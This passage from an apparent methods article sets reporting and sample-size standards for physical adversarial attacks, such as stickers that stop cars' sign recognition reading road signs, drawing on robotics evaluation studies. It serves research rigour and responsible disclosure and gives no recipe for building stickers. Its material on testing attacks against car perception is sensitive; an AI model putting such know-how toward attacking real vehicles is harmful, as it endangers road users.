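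The correction is valid only if the paired scenes are a random sample of the scenes the team wants to draw conclusions about. If the team rendered streets in all weathers but took photographs only on sunny days, the rectifier would correct the rain results using the simulator's error in sunshine. Badithela and colleagues could not fully meet this condition because their extra simulated objects came from a separate collection, which they filtered to resemble the real ones.

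*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends treating simulations and physical trials as separate kinds of evidence. A team can still combine them if it publishes the simulated rate, the real rate and the table of disagreements alongside the combined estimate. Simply adding 19 successes in 40 real trials to 1,200 successes in 2,000 simulated trials would give a rate of 59.8%, which almost entirely reflects the simulated results.

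## Reporting standards for physical attack experiments

Readers can recalculate an interval or discount a patch that succeeded by luck only if the paper reports the necessary details. Most of these details fit in a sentence or a table and need no extra runs. Physical attack research has no agreed reporting standard, but *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* recommends what to report when testing robots, where trials are also slow and the evidence is usually a success rate. Much of its advice applies to physical attacks, so the table below adapts it and adds items specific to attacks.

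| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and unit | The exact claim, and whether one attempt is a frame, run, scene, object or vehicle | The unit determines the sample size |
| Objects and runs | Every pattern printed and every run attempted, including pilots | The best of many patterns looks better than it is |
| Exclusions | Each discarded run, its outcome and the reason | Dropping failures raises the success rate |
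| Controls | Results for the clean object and for a plain patch of the same size | Some errors would happen anyway |
| Order of runs | The date, time and sequence | A change in the light can look like an effect of the pattern |
| Success rule | The rule, written before the first run, including when a run ends | A vague rule lets the scorer's hopes decide close cases |
| Counts | Successes and attempts for each condition, with a named type of interval | A percentage alone does not show how uncertain it is |
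| Video | Uncut recordings of all runs, including failures | Other people can score the runs again |
| System | The model or car, its software version, the camera and the detection threshold | A later version may behave differently |

Reporting excluded runs can be simple. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a test of seven robot control programs on 12 tasks, aimed for 30 runs of each program on each task. It removed two runs because someone had reset the scene incorrectly, and names the two programs affected. Readers can work out that each missing run could have changed that program's success rate on one task by at most about three percentage points.

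Papers should report the exact revision of any released code as part of the system version. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* compared robotics papers with their public code and found eight cases in which the two gave different values or terms. The code may have changed since the experiments, so the survey doesn't treat these differences as evidence that the published results are wrong. But someone who downloads the code a year later may be testing a different version from the one used in the paper.

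### What each kind of claim needs

A demonstration needs only a few runs. The team has to repeat the test with the same object, and also run it with a clean object and with a plain patch. It also has to report how many attempts it made before it got the footage. The team doesn't need to give a confidence interval, because it isn't claiming anything about how often the attack works, but for the same reason the abstract shouldn't call the attack "reliable".

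A reported success rate needs a description of the conditions it covers. "The sticker hides the sign on 80% of drives" means little unless readers know the range of distances, speeds and lighting in those drives. The team then has to spread its runs across those conditions and do enough runs to get a useful confidence interval.

To compare two attacks, researchers need to test both on the same scenes, in mixed order, after a similar amount of tuning, but the conditions don't have to be typical. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation*, the TRI LBM Team (2025) at the Toyota Research Institute deliberately made its robot tasks hard, aiming for success rates of around 50%. The team explains that a success rate depends heavily on how difficult the testers make the task, so the difference between programs is the more important result. Attack researchers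 could likewise test two adversarial patches at distances where both sometimes fail, since two patches that always succeed at 2 metres can't be ranked there. The success rates from such a test would be a poor guide to how well either patch works on a street.

### Success rules and blind scoring

*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* recommends that the person who designed a robot's behaviour write the success rule and that someone else do the scoring, because a second person is more likely to notice gaps in the rule. In one run the paper describes, a robot poured ice from a cup into a sink, paused with the cup over the table, then put the cup down and tipped it over. Of the three authors who watched, two thought the run was a failure and the third thought it was a success.

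Similar doubts can arise when a car displays road signs, because the icon might flicker for half a second or appear just as the car passes the sign. The rule Wang and colleagues used settles such cases by requiring a stop sign icon to appear before the car passes the sign, and a speed limit icon to be on the display at the moment of passing.

The rule must also define when a run ends. When the TRI team tested robots on turning a mug the right way up, the robots did better in reality than in simulation. Simulated runs stopped after a fixed time, while a person decided when to stop the real ones. When the team applied the simulation's time limit to the real runs, the success rate fell to about the same level as in simulation.

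Blinding means that the scorer does not know which version is being tested. The TRI team ran blind, randomised trials with 50 real runs for each combination of task, program and condition, about 1,800 in total. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, the team grouped its runs by starting arrangement and randomised the order of the programs within each group.

Physical attack tests are harder to blind because anyone standing near the sign can see the sticker, but the scoring can still be blind. A team could film the dashboard with a separate camera, cut the clips so that the road isn't visible, and give them in random order to someone who wasn't there. Evtimov and colleagues cropped their photographs by hand, and rougher crops lowered their success rate, so ideally the person cropping wouldn't know which pattern the classifier had to resist. That is impossible when the stickers are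 in plain view, so a fixed cropping rule is the next best thing.

Comparing results from different days can also mislead. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a shirt-folding program that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs. After someone reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same starting arrangements. An exact test gives p = 0.002, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If the researchers had tested an old program before the reorganisation and a new one after it, they might have blamed the new program. A patch team can guard against this by testing the same reference patch at the start of every session.

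### How many runs to plan

The number of runs needed depends on the claim. The first two rows below use the textbook formula for a rate near 50%, which requires the most runs. Comparisons use a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

| Goal | Independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| Estimate a rate to within ±10 points | 97 |
| Estimate a rate to within ±5 points | 385 |
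| Upper bound of 10% after no successes | 29 |
| Upper bound of 5% after no successes | 59 |
| Tell 20% from 80% | 10 per patch |
| Tell 60% from 80% | 82 per patch |
| Tell 60% from 70% | 356 per patch |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs. Success rates near 0% or 100% need fewer runs. For example, a patch that works about 90% of the time needs about 139 runs for a margin of ±5 points. Teams that expect correlated runs should multiply these figures by the design effect. If a team takes three photographs in each pose and the intraclass correlation is 0.5, the design effect is 2, and a margin of ±10 points takes 194 photographs.

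Few robotics teams come close to these numbers. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* surveyed 113 papers, of which 89 tested real robots, and 19 of those did not report the number of runs. Among papers that gave a count for each condition, the most common was 10 runs. Even with 20 runs per patch, a team would have about a one in ten chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%. The survey quotes the TRI team's warning that "many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise due to insufficient statistical power".

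*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* compares two pancake-flipping programs, one that succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and another that succeeded in 11 of 17 (65%). Assuming that every success rate is equally likely before the runs, the paper calculates an 11% probability that the second program is better. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p = 0.26. With ten times as many runs and the same percentages, the evidence would clearly favor the first program. A reader who saw only the percentages couldn't tell these cases apart.

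Matching can reduce the number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* calculates that 57 matched pairs are enough to detect a 20-point difference if the two programs give different outcomes in 30% of pairs. The same formula for 60% against 70% gives these figures:

| Share of pairs with different outcomes | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 155 |
| 30% | 234 |
| 46% | 359 |

The last row assumes that the two outcomes in each pair are unrelated, so matching has no benefit. A small pilot gives a rough idea of which row applies. In Jefferson and Ortiz Marrero's vase experiment, the optimised patch and the white square gave different results in 7 of 20 scenes (35%).

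The survey estimates that a robotics team would need 93 unseen objects to support a claim about new objects with a margin of ±10 points. Similarly, showing that an attack method produces working stickers 80% of the time would require dozens of stickers, each optimised and printed separately. Nearly all physical attack papers should therefore limit their claims to particular stickers and leave the method's overall success rate open.

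A pilot should also check that the model works on the clean object. Shrestha and colleagues found out only after their session that most of their clean photographs were unusable for testing segmentation, and advise future teams to check beforehand. At their rate of 5 usable photographs in 24, a team would need about 466 clean photographs to get 97 usable ones. For detection, they estimate that telling their simulated success rate of 12.1% from zero would take about 100 usable pairs, which they consider achievable with a fixed camera rig.

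### Stopping early

A team that tests for significance after every batch of runs, and stops as soon as the result is significant, raises its chance of a false positive. With five equal batches and a 5% threshold at each test, that chance is about 14%. The same problem arises when a team makes 20 runs, gets a disappointing p-value and adds 20 more.

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, recommend writing a test plan before collecting data. The plan should state the number of runs and how the team will choose the starting conditions. They warn against continuing until enough runs succeed, and against testing while the light changes, for example at sunset. Their statistical method assumes every run comes from the same conditions, and an outdoor test can break this assumption within an hour.

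A sequential test lets researchers check results as they arrive without raising the false alarm rate. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) describes one called STEP for comparing two robot programs. Researchers set the significance level and the maximum number of runs in advance. After each pair of runs, the success counts so far determine whether the test stops in favour of one program or continues. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the test ends without favouring either program.

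STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier sequential tests. It takes only successes and failures as input, so a team could use it to compare two stickers without changing the method, as long as the runs are independent.

Graded scores can reduce the number of trials even further. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a comparison that needed 80 runs when scored as success or failure but only 18 when scored by how much of the task the robot completed. For a stop sign, a graded score could be the distance at which the icon first appears on the dashboard. A sticker that reduces this distance from 40 metres to 10 has had an effect, but a pass-or-fail rule would count the attack as a failure. This score would not work for speed limits in the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, because those cars showed a new limit only as they passed the sign.

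### Rules from biometrics and car testing

Attempts to fool face and fingerprint readers with printed photographs, masks and fake fingers are a close equivalent of physical adversarial attacks. The international standard ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers how to test biometric systems' defences against them. It groups fakes made by the same method into "species" and requires a separate error rate for each. It also uses an error rate for genuine users whom the system wrongly rejects as fakes, which serves as a clean control.

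Reporting a separate rate for each species makes sense because an attacker will choose the one that works. If Wang and colleagues had done the same for their patterns, their main result would have been the two successful stickers instead of the overall rate of 6.67%.

The 2006 edition of ISO/IEC 19795-1, a general standard for biometric performance testing, gives two rules of thumb for test size. The rule of three applies to tests with no errors. Under the rule of 30, a test needs at least 30 errors for 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. An attack that works 5% of the time would need about 600 independent attempts to produce 30 successes, and the 90% confidence interval would still run from 3.5% to 6.5%.

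Car safety tests use far fewer runs because their purpose is to decide whether a car passes. In its 2015 procedure for testing automatic emergency braking, the US road safety regulator NHTSA required a car to meet the criteria in at least five of seven valid runs of each scenario. If runs are independent, a car that brakes correctly 90% of the time passes a scenario 97% of the time, and a car that brakes correctly half the time passes 23% of the time. This rule is reasonable for that purpose but measures reliability poorly, because the 95% confidence interval for the success rate after five successes in seven runs is 29% to 96%.

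Attack researchers could use a fixed number of valid runs with a pass mark set in advance, but they should do more than seven runs if they want to publish a success rate.

### A better use of 42 drives

Wang and colleagues give the most detailed account of why physical attack papers have so few runs. They tested 14 signs (12 with attacks and two clean) three times each, which took more than two hours per car model because they had to drive past the sign, circle back and change the patterns by hand. They estimate that 30 attempts per sign would take at least ten hours, by which time the light would have changed completely.

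These figures also allow a rough estimate of the time per drive and per sign change. If 14 sign changes and 42 drives take 120 minutes, and 14 sign changes and 420 drives take 600 minutes, each drive takes about 1.3 minutes and each sign change about 4.8. Both totals are minimums, so the estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that an extra drive past the same sign takes much less time than changing the sign.

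Wang and colleagues are right that 420 drives would be impractical in one afternoon. But there is little reason to test all 14 signs equally often. Here is another way to use 42 drives with C2, the car that could read both kinds of sign:

| Stage | Signs | Drives |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | All 14 signs once, in random order | 14 |
| Confirmation | Two stickers that worked and one plain sticker, once each per round, for up to nine rounds | 27 |
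| Final check | Clean stop sign | 1 |

The team would randomise the order of the three signs within each round and spread the rounds over the day, with three in the morning, three around noon and three in the late afternoon. A round would take about 18 minutes, so its three signs would face nearly the same light, and changes in light between rounds wouldn't favour one of them. If no sticker worked in the screening stage, the team could repeat that stage twice to get the original design of three drives per sign.

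The stopping rule uses only rounds in which the optimised sticker and the plain one have different outcomes. The team stops testing an optimised sticker once the first seven such rounds all favour it or all favour the plain one. If the pattern made no difference, the chance of this would be 2 × (1/2)^7, or 1.6%. For two optimised stickers, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 3.1%. A sticker that works on 90% of drives would meet the rule within nine rounds about 95% of the time, provided the plain sticker never hides the sign. With three drives per sign, even a perfect result can't reach the usual 5% threshold.

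If both stickers succeeded in seven straight rounds, the team would have used 35 drives and could run the other seven on a second day. The interval for each sticker would be 59% to 100%, compared with 29% to 100% for three successes in three drives. These intervals exclude the screening drives, because the team used those to choose the stickers. A team that wants to cover the late afternoon properly should run all nine rounds anyway.

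This plan needs a sign change before almost every drive, so 42 drives would take a little over four hours instead of two. Reapplying the stickers each time helps show whether the result depends on exact placement. Mounting each pattern on its own sign beforehand would probably make the changes faster.

With this plan, the team also learns less about the stickers that fail. A sticker that works on half of all drives has a 50% chance of failing a single screening drive, but only a 12.5% chance of failing three in a row. All 42 drives still use one car in one place at 5 mph, so the team can't learn from them whether other cars are vulnerable or whether the same methods would produce more working stickers.

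A team with one more afternoon could test the claim of "100%" by driving past the two successful stickers and the plain one 30 times each, in batches of five drives per mounting. By the same estimates, this would take about three hours and 20 minutes. Thirty successes in 30 drives would raise the lower limit to 88% if the drives were independent, though drives that share a mounting wouldn't be entirely independent. The ten-hour estimate is a good reason not to test every sign 30 times, but the most important ones should still be tested more than three times.

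### What conferences require

NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist with each paper. They must state whether the paper reports error bars or other information about the statistical significance of its experiments, and may answer "no" if they justify it. Under the checklist's guidance, authors should also state which sources of variation the error bars capture.

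For physical attacks, the guidance on variation is the useful part. A team could calculate an error bar from 600 frames of one drive and answer "yes". If the team also had to state that the error bar covers only variation between frames, readers would know that it doesn't measure variation between drives.

Security conferences such as USENIX Security have artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind accepted papers and award badges. This suits digital attacks because volunteers can rerun them. They will not rebuild a sign and borrow the same car to repeat a physical attack, but they could rescore the videos and recalculate the intervals if researchers deposited all their recordings. Shrestha and colleagues archived their physical photographs, every optimised patch and the results for each simulated image, which is enough for this kind of check.

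No published study appears to have measured whether either rule has changed how researchers test physical attacks. The nearest evidence is about general reporting habits in robotics. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* found that about two thirds of papers from 2025 onwards stated their number of trials, compared with three fifths of earlier ones. The median number of trials had stayed at about 20 per condition every year since 2024. Conferences can probably get authors to disclose small samples more easily than to collect larger ones.

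### Safety, disclosure and small teams

Safety limits where and how researchers can test. Wang and colleagues made sure nobody else was on their parking roof and that the altered signs weren't visible from public roads. The speed limit there was 5 mph. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres at that speed, but less than four seconds at 30 mph. The slow approach gave the cars much more time to detect each sign, which probably made the attacks look weaker than they would on a street. More drives would not remove this bias, so a paper should give the speed next to the success rate. Scale models, such as the die-cast vehicles that Shrestha and colleagues used, are safer, but they support an even narrower claim.

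Disclosure to manufacturers can conflict with reporting the system version. Wang and colleagues informed the makers of all four cars and agreed not to identify the models. They listed five models, four of which they had tested, without saying which was C2. This protects the companies, and perhaps drivers, until the fault is fixed, but another team can't simply retest C2, and readers can't check whether a software update has solved the problem. Publishing uncut dashboard video would also conflict with such an agreement, because the display would reveal the make.

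Delaying publication of these details would be a reasonable compromise. The team could give the manufacturer the full record immediately, then publish the model and software version after a fix or on an agreed date. It could also withhold the printable file of a sticker that still works. The team can still publish its counts, controls and exclusions in the first version of the paper, since these don't help anyone attack a car. The conflict doesn't arise for public models such as YOLO, which anyone can already download and test.

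The objection about small teams is strongest against a minimum number of runs. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* proposes a protocol that compares two robot programs on three tasks and requires 942 real runs, or about 16 hours at one minute each. Its author, an independent researcher, says that nobody has carried it out. At six minutes per drive, including a sign change, a car team would need about 94 hours for the same number of runs. Such a minimum would mainly exclude people who have to borrow or rent their cars.

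A fairer standard would require complete reporting and let the number of runs limit the claim. A student team whose sticker works in 9 of 10 independent drives could report an interval of 55% to 99.7% and say that the sticker usually worked under those conditions. Reviewers would have to accept that modest result instead of asking for four more stickers with two drives each. In robotics, they would have to prefer 57 matched trials on one task to 20 unmatched trials on five, but the survey reports no sign of such a change.
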